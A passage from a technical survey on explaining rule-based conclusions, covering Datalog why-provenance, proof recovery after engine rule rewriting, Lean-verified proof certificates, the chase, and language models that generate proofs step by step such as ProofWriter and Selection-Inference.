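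De Kleer's ATMS would keep only the minimal supports, {f3} and {f1,f2}. Database researchers have instead tried to exclude unnatural derivations by restricting the proof trees. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* examines three restrictions.

In a non-recursive tree, no sentence occurs again below itself. This condition excludes the three supports that contain f4 and keeps the other two.

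A proof tree has minimal depth if no other proof tree of the same sentence is shallower. For reach(a,c), only the direct tree qualifies, so {f3} is the only support left. A user who discovers that f3 is a typing error would again not learn about the route through b.

In an unambiguous tree, every occurrence of a sentence has the same subtree below it. For pair(c,c), this excludes the two trees in which one traveller goes directly and the other goes through b, because each of them proves reach(a,c) in two different ways. This leaves pair(c,c) with the supports {f3} and {f1,f2}, without the needlessly large {f1,f2,f3}. An unambiguous tree is also non-recursive, since a subtree that contained a copy of itself would never end. Calautti and colleagues point out that every sentence with a proof tree has an unambiguous one, so the restriction never leaves a derived sentence without an explanation.

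### The difficulty of checking one support

*The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* also determines how hard it is to check a proposed support. The Datalog program is fixed, and the input is a database, a derived sentence and a set of facts from the database. The task is to decide whether some proof tree of the sentence has exactly those facts at its leaves.

For recursive programs, in which a sentence may depend on others with the same predicate, this problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a given proof is suitable, but nobody knows a method that always finds a suitable proof quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Deriving the sentence takes only polynomial time, so explaining an answer completely can be much harder than computing it.

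The problem remains NP-complete even for linear programs, in which each rule has at most one derived premise. This is a worst-case result, and the problem is easy for R1 and R2, although they form a linear program. A set of links is a support of reach(a,c) exactly when a single walk from a to c uses all of them and no others, which a computer can test quickly. For some other linear programs, no fast test is known.

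The problem is difficult because the tree must use exactly the facts in the set. Running the engine on those facts shows whether they are enough to derive a sentence, but finding one tree that uses all of them may require trying a huge number of combinations.

Proof trees can be enormous, so even a correct one may be slow to verify, but the paper shows that a compact version always exists. In a very deep tree, one sentence may occur many times on the path from the root to a leaf. Its support can only stay the same or shrink further down the path. With four input facts, a sentence that occurs five times on the path must therefore have the same support at two of those places. Replacing the upper subtree with the lower one makes the tree shallower without changing its support. After reducing the depth in this way, the proof limits how many different subtrees each sentence has, and then merges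 identical subtrees so that each appears only once.

For the four links, this argument guarantees that every support has a tree with at most 72 levels of firings (18 possible sentences times four input facts), though five levels are enough.

Without recursion, checking a support becomes easy. Suppose a program considers only routes of one or two links. However large the database is, a proof tree can have only two shapes, so the check is a comparison with two patterns. The proposed set must contain either a link from a to c, or a link from a to some point and another from that point to c, and nothing else. The paper places such checks in AC0, a very low complexity class whose problems a computer can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps. None of the three restrictions on proof trees changes either result. (A non-recursive proof tree can belong to a recursive program, as the direct tree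 for reach(a,c) does.)

### Two numbers for each fact

An engine that processes millions of facts cannot store a polynomial for each one. Soufflé, a Datalog engine for analysing large programs, can use the method of Zhao, Subotić and Scholz, which stores only a rule number and a proof-tree height for each derived sentence. From the four links, Soufflé derives all nine possible reach sentences, so it stores 18 extra numbers, even though each sentence has infinitely many proof trees.

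Suppose a user asks why b reaches b. The program rebuilds a proof from the root down:

1. The store lists reach(b,b) with R2 and height 3. The program looks for an instance of R2 with this conclusion and premises of lower height, and it finds reach(b,a) and f1.
2. reach(b,a) has R2 and height 2. The program finds reach(b,c) and f4.
3. reach(b,c) has R1 and height 1, so its premise must be an input fact, which is f2.

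Each step is a search for the premises of one known rule. During the run, the engine has to maintain the two numbers but doesn't need to store the premises or build trees. It does the remaining work only for sentences that someone asks about, which are usually a tiny part of the output.

One tree is often what a programmer needs to find a fault. A common use of Datalog is pointer analysis, which works out which variables each pointer in a program might refer to. Andersen's method, a classic version, needs only four rules, and two of them are enough for a small example:

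```
P1   points(p,v)  if  address(p,v)
P2   points(p,v)  if  assign(p,q) and points(q,v)
```

Suppose a program first makes q point to x, then copies q into p, and then makes q point to y. The analysis reports that p may point to y, which cannot happen because the program copied q before changing it. The rebuilt tree shows that rule P2 derived this from two premises, that q is copied into p and that q points to y. Both premises are correct, so the programmer can see that the rule ignores the order of the statements.

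Andersen's method deliberately ignores this order. It accepts some false alarms in return for a simpler analysis that still covers every order in which the statements might run. The proof tree does not include this trade-off, which is part of the rule rationale, so a programmer who knows only the tree might "repair" P2 and break the design.

The stored numbers are not enough to answer every question, however. For reach(a,c), they lead only to f3. A user who wants to know whether reach(a,c) depends on f3 also needs its other supports.

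### Listing supports one at a time

Calautti and colleagues report that until 2020, only a couple of projects had tried to compute why-provenance for recursive programs, and those did so for all answers at once. Later methods concentrate on one answer that a user has chosen. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* describes one that lists the supports in turn:

1. Collect every rule instance that could play a part in deriving the sentence.
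2. Write a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the unambiguous proofs within this collection. Much of the formula is there to exclude circles.
3. Give the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a formula. The solution yields one support.
4. Add a condition that excludes this support, and return to step 3 until no solution is left.

For reach(a,c) with four links, suppose the solver first finds {f3}. The new condition requires f3 to be absent or at least one of f1, f2 and f4 to be present. The solver then finds {f1,f2}, and after that there are no more solutions.

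The researchers tried this on a laptop, using databases of 68,000 to 6.8 million facts for Andersen's pointer analysis. For each database they picked five answers at random. Steps 1 and 2 took seconds for the three smaller databases and half a minute to a minute for the two largest. After that, most supports took less than a millisecond each to find. The worst case that makes the problem NP-complete was evidently rare in these data, though five answers per database is a small sample.

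### A few supports out of thousands

A fast method can produce far more supports than anyone wants to read. The road with ten forks has 1,024 supports, many of which differ at only one fork. Calautti and colleagues therefore look for a small number k of supports that differ as much as possible. They define the distance between two supports as the number of facts that occur in only one of them, and maximise the sum of the distances between all pairs.

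On the road with ten forks, the best two supports are routes that take opposite branches at every fork. They share no links, so the user learns that closing any one link would still leave a route.

The measure works less well with unnatural derivations. For the four links, {f3} is at distance 3 from {f1,f2} but at distance 4 from {f1,f2,f4}. If all proof trees are allowed, the most diverse pair therefore includes a derivation that pointlessly returns to a. Unambiguous trees allow only the supports {f3} and {f1,f2}.

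A set with the largest sum can also contain near-duplicates. Suppose a user asks for three routes along the road with ten forks, and the program has already chosen two that differ at every fork. At each fork, a third route matches one of them and differs from the other, so its distances to the two always add up to 40, even if it differs from the first route at only one fork. Calautti and colleagues suggest that future work could maximise the smallest distance instead, which would rule out such a choice.

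Finding the best set is NP-hard, even for a fixed program with a single rule, because there are so many sets to choose from. The road with ten forks, for example, has more than nine trillion sets of five routes. Recursion is not the cause, since a single rule that depended on its own conclusions would never derive anything.

Calautti and colleagues gave the problem to an optimisation program and tested it on social networks, medical data and the code of large programs such as Linux. The optimisation program usually finished in seconds for up to three supports, although some cases took minutes. For four or five supports, many of the harder cases exceeded the ten-minute limit.

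A greedy method is much faster. It picks one support, then repeatedly adds the support with the largest total distance from those already chosen. The total distance between the chosen supports is always at least half of the best possible total. In the tests, most runs took less than a second, and the average total for three or more supports was almost as good as the best. The worst average was for pairs of supports in a Facebook network, where the best total was 1.4 times the greedy one.

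The need for such a selection depends on the data. In a random sample of 100 answers for each database, 77 of the answers for a web server's code had at least five supports, compared with six for a network of Bitcoin users. Most of the answers for Galen, a medical ontology, had only one support.

### Explaining a missing fact

Lee and colleagues designed PUG to explain both why a sentence is in the output and why one is missing. It handles Datalog programs with negation but without recursion. Their example looks for pairs of cities that a traveller can connect with exactly one change of train, but not directly:

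```
onechange(x,y)  if  train(x,z) and train(z,y) and not train(x,y)
```

A traveller can get from New York to Seattle by changing in Washington or Chicago. Both derivations also require that there is no direct train, so PUG's explanation includes a fact that is not in the database. The algebra can represent an absence with a separate symbol. If t1 and t2 are the trains through Washington, t3 and t4 the trains through Chicago, and n the absence of a direct train, the value is (t1·t2 + t3·t4)·n. When the railway introduces a direct train, n becomes 0 and the conclusion disappears, whereas adding a fact to a program without negation can never remove a conclusion.

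No such connection exists in the other direction, from Seattle to New York. The database contains four cities, so z has four possible values, and PUG shows why each one fails. Washington fails because no train runs from Seattle to Washington or from Washington to New York. PUG leaves out the condition that there must be no direct train, since that condition is met. It uses only cities that occur in the data or the query, so it would not include a connection through Denver if Denver occurred in neither.

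MYCIN also explained missing conclusions, using its record of the rules that had failed during the consultation. PUG instead responds to the question by adding rules to the program that list the possible derivations, both successful and failed. It uses the cities in the question to restrict the search, and it translates the resulting program into ordinary database queries. The explanation is correct about the data, but it is not a history of the run, since an engine can find connections without trying every city in every position.

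The number of failed attempts soon becomes a problem. In *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2020), an analyst at Airbnb wants to know why no shared rooms are available in Queen Anne, Seattle, on a certain date. The example has only six listings and four entries about availability. But the rule's variables for listing number, name, property type, neighbourhood and price can take 6, 6, 3, 5 and 4 values respectively. The derivation can therefore fail in 6·6·3·5·4 = 2,160 ways, and in about 15 trillion ways with the full data.

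Most of these failures are meaningless because they combine the number of one listing with the name of another. Only two of the six listings are shared rooms in Queen Anne, and combined with the four prices, they account for just eight of the 2,160 failures. A single failure picked at random, such as listing 8403 being unavailable at 130 dollars, will not satisfy the analyst's manager either, since that listing might have been available at another price.

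Lee and colleagues summarise the failures with patterns that fix some values and leave others open. One pattern covers all shared rooms in Queen Anne apartments, at any price, and shows that none was available on that date. A pattern with more fixed values is more informative but covers fewer failures, so the method looks for a small set of patterns that balances informativeness and coverage. Because 15 trillion failures are too many to list, the method generates random combinations of values, discards the few that succeed, and summarises the remaining sample.

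### Short proofs and shallow proofs

A support lists facts that are enough to derive the conclusion, but not the steps of the derivation. If the reader needs the steps, the system has to choose a proof. Researchers have studied this choice mainly for description logics, a family of languages for defining the terms of a field. For example, a description logic can state that every pneumonia is a lung disease. A collection of such statements is called an ontology.

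Many tools for ontologies show a justification, which is a minimal set of statements that entails the conclusion. In *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (2020), Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues point out that it can be hard to see why the conclusion follows from even a small justification. They treat a justification as an extreme case of a proof, with one big step from the statements to the conclusion. A proof with smaller steps is easier to check but may be very long, so they investigate how hard it is to find a short one.

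The answer depends on what "short" means. Suppose G follows from P and Q together. One can prove P from three facts and Q from three others, or prove both from a lemma L, which itself follows from three facts:

```
Separate proofs               Shared lemma

G                             G
+-- P                         +-- P
|   +-- three facts           |   +-- L
|                             |       +-- three facts
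+-- Q                         |
    +-- three other facts     +-- Q
                                  +-- L, as above
```

The proof that uses the shared lemma L is smaller if each sentence counts once. If the proof has to be a tree, it must repeat L and its three facts, and the separate proofs are smaller. They are also shallower. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues also compared proofs by depth in *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (2021), because they think depth reflects how much of a proof the person or program checking it must keep in memory at once.

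The last two columns of the table show how hard it is to decide whether a proof within a given limit exists. The first of these is for logics in which the number of possible proof steps grows moderately with the ontology, and the second is for logics in which it can grow exponentially:

| Measure | Separate proofs | Shared lemma | Moderate growth | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, counting each sentence once | 9 | 7 | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
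| Tree size, counting every repetition | 9 | 11 | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Depth | 2 | 3 | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |

Tree size is easier to minimise because the best tree for G always consists of the best tree for P and the best tree for Q. A program can therefore start with the smallest trees and build up, much as a route planner extends the shortest routes it has found so far. This does not work for size, because the best proof of P on its own uses three facts and ignores L, and the same is true of Q. The lemma is worth using only when P and Q share it, so a program that considers them separately will not find the best proof of G.

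Whichever measure is used, the proof may or may not describe what the reasoner did. The 2020 paper takes some proofs from ELK, a reasoner that applies a fixed set of rules, much like a Datalog engine. ELK reports only the rule instances it used, so even the shortest proof in its output consists of steps it took. The paper builds other proofs by forgetting, an operation that removes a term from an ontology while preserving what the ontology entails about the remaining terms. A program can get from the original statements to the conclusion by removing the terms that the conclusion does not contain, and present each stage as a proof step.

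Alrabbaa and colleagues found that proofs built by forgetting often scored better than ELK's on several measures of complexity. These measures are calculated from the proofs, so they do not show which proofs people find easier to understand. The proofs built by forgetting are also reconstructed, so a programmer looking for a fault in ELK would still need ELK's own proofs.

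## When the engine runs different rules from those people wrote, 2020–2026

Even an engine's proof can contain rules that its user never wrote. MYCIN's interpreter applied the rules as people had written them, so its trace was also an argument in their terms. Modern Datalog engines usually rewrite the rules before running them, because the clearest version of a rule may be slow to run.

Suppose an author defines routes like this:

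```
R1   reach(x,y)  if  link(x,y)
R4   reach(x,z)  if  reach(x,y) and reach(y,z)
```

R4 joins any two routes that meet, whereas R2 in the earlier examples adds one link at a time. With R1, either rule derives the same routes from any set of links, but the amount of work differs. A chain of 100 links contains 5,050 routes. R4 can fire on it in 166,650 ways, because it can split a long route at any intermediate point. R2 can fire in only 4,950 ways, one for each route of two or more links. An engine may therefore replace R4 with R2. Replacing R2 with R4 can also make sense, because R4 can double the length of the longest route in each round. R4 derives all the routes in the chain in eight rounds, while R2 needs 100.

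Engines also use more general methods of rewriting:

- Magic sets restrict forward chaining to sentences that could help to answer a particular question. If a user asks whether b reaches d, the engine builds only routes that start at b.
- Unfolding replaces a premise with the premises of a rule that derives it. If the engine unfolds reach(x,y) in R2 using R1, it gets a rule that derives a two-link route directly from two links.
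- Removing redundant parameters drops arguments that no answer needs. If the user wants only a list of places at the end of some route, the engine can store reached(y) and forget where each route began.
- Static filtering moves a condition to the earliest point where the engine can check it. If the program outputs only routes from the start of the 100-link chain, the engine can apply this condition in R1. Together with R2, it then derives 100 routes instead of 5,050.

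In *Rule Rewriting Revisited*, Hanisch and Krötzsch (2026) trace static filtering to 1986 work by Kifer and Lozinskii that later researchers had overlooked. They report that it can make rule systems about ten times faster on real-world data. A correct rewriting preserves the program's answers but can change every step that leads to them.

### Two proofs of one route

Ivliev and colleagues illustrate the change with three links, from a to b, b to c and c to d. These are two proof trees for the route from a to d:

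```
With R1 and R2                   With R1 and R4

reach(a,d)                       reach(a,d)
   |  by R2                         |  by R4
   +-- reach(a,c)                   +-- reach(a,c)
   |      |  by R2                  |      |  by R4
   |      +-- reach(a,b)            |      +-- reach(a,b)
   |      |      |  by R1           |      |      |  by R1
   |      |      +-- link(a,b)      |      |      +-- link(a,b)
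   |      |                         |      |
   |      +-- link(b,c)             |      +-- reach(b,c)
   |                                |             |  by R1
   +-- link(c,d)                    |             +-- link(b,c)
                                    |
                                    +-- reach(c,d)

|  by R1

+-- link(c,d)
```

If the author wrote R4 and the engine replaced it with R2, the left tree explains what the engine did, and the right tree explains the conclusion using the author's rules. An author who sees only the left tree has to work out where R2 came from. The system also has nowhere to show any reason the author stored for believing R4, because R4 does not occur in that tree.

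Ivliev and colleagues study how to convert the engine's proof tree into one that uses the author's rules. They define a proof transformation as a function that turns any proof tree for an output sentence under the engine's program into a proof of the same sentence, from the same input, under the author's program. Such a function exists only if the engine's program never outputs a sentence that the author's program would not. A rewritten program that misses some of the original's answers would still meet this condition.

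The simplest method goes like this:

1. Collect the input facts at the leaves of the engine's tree.
2. Run the author's rules on these facts alone. For each new sentence, store the rule instance that produced it.
3. Start at the conclusion and follow the stored rule instances back to the input facts.

For the left tree, step 1 collects the three links. R1 then derives three one-link routes, and R4 joins them into reach(a,c) and reach(b,d). In the next round, R4 can derive reach(a,d) by splitting the route at either b or c, so the method may return the tree on the right or another that goes through reach(b,d). Like Wick and Thompson's REX, the method searches for a new argument after the run, but it can use only the author's rules and the facts that the engine's proof used. It takes polynomial time in the size of the proof. A proof often has few leaves even when the database has millions of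 facts, so this can take much less computation than running the author's rules on the whole database.

### How hard recovery can be

Probably no method takes fundamentally less computation in every case. To show this, Ivliev and colleagues construct two programs that read a description of a logic circuit's gates, wiring and input values. The original program works out whether each gate's output is true or false. It has one rule that derives the sentence "goal" if the final output is true, and another that derives it if the output is false. The engine's program checks only that every gate gets its inputs from somewhere, and derives "goal" for the same circuits without computing any values.

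The programs give the same answer, but a proof under the author's rules must include the value of the final gate, so recovering that proof requires evaluating the circuit. Circuit evaluation is PTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems cannot be solved with very little memory or sped up dramatically by parallel computing.

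The result holds when the engine's proof is a proof graph, a compact form in which a sentence used in several steps appears only once. For proof trees, Ivliev and colleagues prove only that the problem is LogCFL-hard. LogCFL is a class of probably easier problems, such as deciding whether a string of symbols fits a given grammar. Nobody knows yet whether recovery from trees is easier than recovery from graphs.

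The recovered proof also has to be a graph, because the corresponding tree may be far too large to write down. In another example, the engine and the author use these rules to find every point that is reachable from a starting point:

```
Engine                          Author

r(x)  if  s(x)                  r(x)  if  s(x)
r(y)  if  r(x) and e(x,y)       r(y)  if  p(x) and q(x) and e(x,y)
                                p(x)  if  r(x)
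                                q(x)  if  r(x)
```

Here s marks the starting point and e is a link. Under the author's rules, each step along the path needs both p(x) and q(x), and each of these needs its own copy of the proof of r(x), so the tree doubles with every link. For a path of 20 links, the tree contains the starting fact 2²⁰ times, or more than a million. The proof graph contains only 82 sentences, because p(x) and q(x) can share one proof of r(x).

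### Translating a proof step by step

Rerunning the author's rules does not use the structure of the engine's proof. As an alternative, Ivliev and colleagues describe two languages for specifying how to convert that structure.

A proof tree homomorphism replaces each step independently. For each of the engine's rules, it uses a template, a small proof of the same step in the author's rules. The template for R2 uses R1 to derive reach(y,z) from link(y,z), then uses R4 to join this to reach(x,y). Applying this template twice to the left tree above gives the right tree.

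The test for such templates replaces each engine rule's variables with new constants, treats its premises as facts, and checks whether the author's rules derive its conclusion. R2 passes because R1 and R4 derive reach(1,3) from reach(1,2) and link(2,3). The opposite translation, where the author wrote R2 and the engine runs R4, fails because the premises are reach(1,2) and reach(2,3), and R2 needs a link to extend a route. R1 and R2 can derive every route that R1 and R4 derive from links, but they cannot reproduce each R4 step separately.

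For such cases, Ivliev and colleagues use formulas of monadic second-order logic, which can describe sets of nodes as well as single nodes. The formulas define the new tree in terms of the whole old one. To translate a proof with R4 into one with R2, they keep the one-link steps, order them from left to right and discard the steps that used R4. They then build the route link by link, taking its starting point from the root of the old tree.

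The formulas can also reverse static filtering, by moving a condition back to the rule where the author put it. If the engine dropped the starting points of routes, the formulas can recover them from the links at the bottom of the tree. A computer can carry out any of these translations using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the proof tree's size. Formulas in this language probably can't reverse some rewritings, because doing so seems to need more memory than that.

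The Dresden group is adding proof transformations to its Datalog engine, Nemo. The group has not yet measured how long the transformations take on realistic data.

### A recovered proof is not a log

A recovered proof is sound under the author's rules, but it does not record the steps the engine took. In the example, the tree on the right includes R4, which the engine never fired.

This does not matter to an author who wants to know whether the rules express what they were meant to. Shapiro's debugging method works on any proof tree of a false conclusion, and a recovered tree is even better here than the engine's own. If the links are buses and the passenger misses a connection, the method would trace the error in the left tree to R2, which the author did not write, and in the right tree to R4, which the author can correct.

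The recovered proof is misleading for an author trying to speed up the program. The author might see R4 in the proof, count its 166,650 possible firings on the 100-link chain, and replace R4 with R2. The engine had already made that change, so the program would run no faster. To find a slow rule, the author needs a record of which rules the engine ran and how long it spent on each.

A recovered proof can also hide a bug in the engine. Suppose the engine runs R2 but fails to check that the route ends where the link begins. It derives reach(a,d) from reach(a,b) and link(c,d), and then reach(a,c) from reach(a,d) and link(b,c). Both steps are wrong, although both conclusions are true. If a user asks about reach(a,c), the leaves of the engine's tree are all three links. The author's rules derive reach(a,c) from these, so the simple method returns a valid proof. If the user asks about reach(a,d)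 instead, the leaves are only link(a,b) and link(c,d), and the author's rules cannot derive reach(a,d) from them. The recovery fails, which suggests a fault in the engine or its rewriting.

### Bugs that come from optimisation

People trust rule engines in large part because rule-based reasoning is simple. Gerlach (2026), in *The Chase in Lean*, points out that each optimisation adds something users have to trust. Zhang, Wang and Rigger (2024), in *Finding Cross-rule Optimization Bugs in Datalog Engines*, examined 222 bug reports for the Soufflé engine and found 39 logic bugs, which make an engine return wrong results without warning. Faulty optimisations caused 21 of these.

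Deopt, a tool for testing Datalog engines, generates a Datalog program one rule at a time. It has the engine run each rule separately, with the results of earlier rules supplied as plain facts, which prevents any optimisation that involves several rules. It then has the engine run the whole program at once. If the results differ, the engine has a bug.

Deopt found 30 new bugs, 13 of them logic bugs, in three engines. In one test, the engine CozoDB had to find which points have a successor two steps away. The links ran from 0 to 1 and from 1 to itself, so the answer should have been 0 and 1, but CozoDB returned only 1. Its developers traced the fault to their code for semi-naive evaluation, and another wrong result to their code for magic sets. In Soufflé, one wrong result occurred only in provenance mode, which programmers switch on to get explanations, so switching it on to investigate a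 conclusion could have introduced a new error.

Deopt generates its programs at random, so the tests do not show how often ordinary users encounter such bugs. The reports for Soufflé are better evidence that optimisation causes trouble in practice, though they cover only one engine and only the bugs somebody noticed.

### Checking the proof instead of the engine

One response is to write an engine and prove its code correct. Researchers have built a few such engines, but these cannot yet handle as much data as the optimised ones. In *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean* (2025), Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues leave the engine unchanged and check its results. The engine supplies a proof of its conclusion, called a certificate, which a separate program checks. They wrote this checker in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that can verify mathematical proofs about programs.

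To check a proof tree, the checker takes each inner node with the nodes directly below it and looks for a rule with the same predicates in the same order, so the certificate does not have to name the rule. It then tries to replace the rule's variables with constants so that the rule matches the step exactly. In one test, Tantow and colleagues added an extra premise to a correct step, and the checker rejected it because no rule had that form.

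For a proof graph, the checker must also rule out circular arguments. It can search the graph for cycles, or it can require the engine to list the sentences in order, with every premise before its conclusion. An ordered list is faster to check, and an engine should be able to produce one easily, since it derives sentences in that order.

Tantow and colleagues used Nemo to produce certificates for four tasks:

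| Task | Nemo's reasoning time | Proof trees | Ordered proof graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route along a chain of 1,000 links | 59 s | 320 KB, 0.1 s | 320 KB, 0.1 s |
| All 5,050 routes along a chain of 100 links | under 0.1 s | 53 MB, 2.7 s | 564 KB, 0.1 s |
| One route of 20 links, with rules that double the tree at each step | under 0.1 s | 313 MB, 16 s | 12 KB, under 0.1 s |
| 1,000 conclusions from the medical ontology Galen | 7.8 s | 8.7 MB, 0.3 s | 4.4 MB, 0.2 s |

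The last two columns give the size of the certificates and the time needed to check them. The reasoning times exclude the extra time for recording proofs. For Galen, trees do almost as well as graphs, which suggests that proofs in real applications are rarely deep. Nemo derived more than 1.8 million facts in this task, so the check covered only a small random sample.

### What a certificate guarantees

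Tantow and colleagues used Lean to prove that the checker accepts a tree exactly when it is a valid proof tree, and that a sentence has such a tree exactly when the rules and input facts entail it. So if the checker accepts a certificate, the rules and input facts entail its conclusion, even if the engine has bugs. Users still have to trust Lean and the program that reads the rules and the certificate from a file.

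The guarantee applies to the rules the checker receives. If it receives R1 and R4, it rejects the left tree above, because neither rule derives a route from a shorter route and a link. If it receives R1 and R2, it accepts the tree, but nobody has checked that the engine was right to replace R4. A user who wants a certificate for the author's rules therefore needs a recovered proof. Once the checker accepts this proof, the user need not trust the engine, the rewriting or the program that recovered the proof. The certificate is still no evidence about the run, since the flawless proof of reach(a,c) would pass even though the engine had made two mistakes.

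The input facts need a separate check. In the experiments, the prototype treated every sentence without premises as an input fact, so an engine could have added a link from a to d that was not in the input, and the certificate would still have passed. Tantow and colleagues recommend listing the assumed facts explicitly in real use. Even then, someone has to check that the system read the facts correctly from their source.

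A certificate also cannot show that an answer is missing, because there is no conclusion to certify, as when CozoDB left out 0. The Lean program includes a first version of a test for missing answers, which checks whether any rule could add another sentence to a given set. The test would be slow on large sets because it has to try every way the premises of each rule could match. The checker does not yet handle negation or calculations over many facts, such as totals.

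The rule author still has to judge whether the rules and facts are true. For example, the checker will accept a bus route from a to c even if the passenger would miss the connection at b.

### Rules that introduce new individuals

Datalog rules can only combine constants that are already in the input, but some ontologies need rules that introduce new ones. For example, a bus company might state that no bus line ends at a stop without an onward connection:

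```
R5   link(y,z) for some z  if  link(x,y)
```

Forward chaining with rules of this kind is called the chase. From link(a,b), R5 derives a link from b to a stop that is not in the input, so the engine has to create a name for that stop. Gerlach uses names that record where each new stop came from. This one might be named next(b), where "next" identifies R5 and its variable z, and b is the value of y. R5 then applies to the new link and introduces next(next(b)), and the process continues forever.

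Such a name explains a little of the derivation. A reader who sees next(next(b)) can tell that R5 fired twice, starting from b. The name does not include the value of x, so the reader cannot tell which link to b caused the first firing. In Gerlach's definition of the chase, each step also stores the rule and all the values that produced it.

The same rule may fire in one version of the chase and not in another. Suppose there is also a link from b back to a. The restricted chase adds nothing, because each stop already has an onward link. The Skolem chase checks only whether the exact sentence it would add is already there. It doesn't find link(b,next(b)), so it adds this link and never terminates. An explanation of why next(b) exists therefore depends on the version of the chase as well as on the rules.

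No program can decide for every set of rules whether the chase will stop, so researchers have designed tests that recognise many safe cases. One family of tests runs a similar procedure on an artificial database that stands in for every possible input. If the procedure finishes without producing a name nested inside itself, such as next(next(b)), the chase will stop on any real input. Otherwise, the test gives no guarantee.

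Specialists have published mistakes about whether the chase stops. A 2018 paper claimed that, for one version of the problem, a program could at least confirm that the chase stops in every case where it does. Later research showed that no program can do this. A 2017 paper proposed a test for rules that make the chase run for ever, but its proof had a counterexample, and a corrected test appeared in 2023.

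Gerlach responded with a library of about 19,000 lines of Lean that defines the chase and contains proofs checked by Lean. Gerlach proves that, for rules without "or" in their conclusions, the chase produces a most general model, which satisfies all the rules and facts without adding any connection that they do not require. For instance, the chase leaves open whether next(b) is a new stop or another name for a. Gerlach also proves that a general form of the termination tests is correct, including for rules that mention particular constants, which some of the original tests did not cover.

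The library describes the chase mathematically but cannot yet run it. Gerlach suggests building a verified implementation on top of it. The certificate checker does not yet accept rules like R5, although Tantow and colleagues expect proofs that use such rules to have a similar structure to those of ordinary Datalog.

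## Language models that generate conclusions step by step, 2020–2026

Every system described so far derives a sentence by matching a stored rule against stored facts, so another program can check the step by repeating the match. A language model is instead a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage one word or part of a word at a time. Given the links and rules in English, it may write "a reaches c, because there is a link from a to c", but no code has applied R1 and recorded the step.

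When a language model writes "because", the word guarantees much less than it did in MYCIN. The conclusion may not follow from the premise. Even if it does, the model may have reached it another way. In a puzzle about whether two places are connected, for example, it may have answered yes because most places in such puzzles are connected, and its explanation would read the same. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers tried to regain some of the lost guarantees by asking the model for one small step at a time and using an ordinary program to control its input.

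### A whole proof or one step at a time

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson showed in 2020 that a language model can learn to judge whether a statement follows from facts and rules in English. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) then compared two ways of getting a model to write proofs as well. In one example, the question is whether Charlie is quiet. Charlie is blue and big. Blue people are kind, kind people are young, and people who are big and young are quiet.

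The all-at-once version writes the answer and the complete proof as a single string, from left to right. The answer comes first, so the model produces it before any step of the proof.

The iterative version works like this:

1. The model receives all the facts and rules. It writes one new sentence that follows by a single rule, such as "Charlie is kind", and cites the facts and the rule behind it.
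2. A program adds the new sentence to the model's input.
3. The program repeats steps 1 and 2 until the model writes "None".
4. The program looks for the question among the new sentences and assembles its proof from the steps.

This is the forward-chaining loop, with a language model in place of the matching step.

Tafjord and colleagues generated their questions from small Datalog-style rule sets and put them into English with templates, so they knew every correct proof. A proof counted only if it matched one of these exactly. They trained both versions on questions that needed up to three steps in a row and tested them on questions that needed up to five:

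| Depth of proof | Correct answers, all at once | Correct answers, iterative | Correct proofs, all at once | Correct proofs, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 99.7% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 98.9% | 27.4% | 87.8% |

The all-at-once version does slightly better on short proofs and much worse on proofs longer than those in its training data. The iterative version writes one step per round, so a longer proof only takes more rounds. In another version of the test, which also allowed "unknown" as an answer, the all-at-once model answered 93.7% of the deepest questions correctly but gave a correct proof for only 35.1%. For more than half of these questions, it gave the right answer with a wrong proof, so the proof did not describe how the model reached its answer.

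One can test a proof generated all at once by asking the model separately whether each step is correct. A model can pass this test without having used the steps to reach its conclusion. About half of the correct depth-5 proofs in the table failed even this test.

Tafjord and colleagues call the iterative proofs faithful by definition, because the program builds them from steps that the model took. This is true of the connections between steps. For example, "Charlie is young" was in the input when the model wrote "Charlie is quiet". Within a step, however, the model receives all the facts and rules and writes the citation itself, so each step is a small proof generated all at once. The model could write "Charlie is quiet" because quiet people are common in its training data, and then cite a rule that fits. At depth 1, the iterative version got 99.8% of the answers right but only 95.4% of the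 proofs, so it probably did sometimes reach a true conclusion and cite the wrong support.

Like other forward chaining, the loop also has the drawback of deriving every conclusion it can before it checks the question. Each new sentence lengthens the input, and by default the model accepts only 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

Like Cyc, ProofWriter can suggest what is missing when a conclusion has no proof. Tafjord and colleagues trained a model to list every fact that would complete a proof by itself. The model gave exactly the right list for about 94% of the test questions, but did worse when the completed proof was long. On one set of questions, it found 98% of the facts that completed a one-step proof and 76% of those that completed a four-step proof.

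### Hiding the question from the inference

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) divided each step between two calls to a language model, one to choose the premises and one to draw the conclusion. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) then added a way to decide when to stop. In its example, the question is what would most effectively reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The context, which is the text the system may reason from, contains three sentences: a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, airports have runways, and congestion usually decreases as the number of pathways increases.

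1. The selection model receives the question and the numbered sentences. It outputs only numbers, in this case those of the first two sentences.
2. A program replaces the numbers with the sentences.
3. The inference model receives these two sentences without the question. It writes that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, and the program adds this to the context.
4. A model called the halter receives the question and the new sentence, and outputs whether it can answer yet. It cannot, so the program returns to step 1.
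5. The selection model picks the new sentence and the one about congestion. The inference model writes that congestion usually decreases as the number of runways at an airport increases.
6. The halter now outputs "yes". It receives this last sentence and the list of possible answers, again without the question, and picks the closest match, which is to build more runways.

Another model scores unfinished chains so that the program can pursue the most promising ones.

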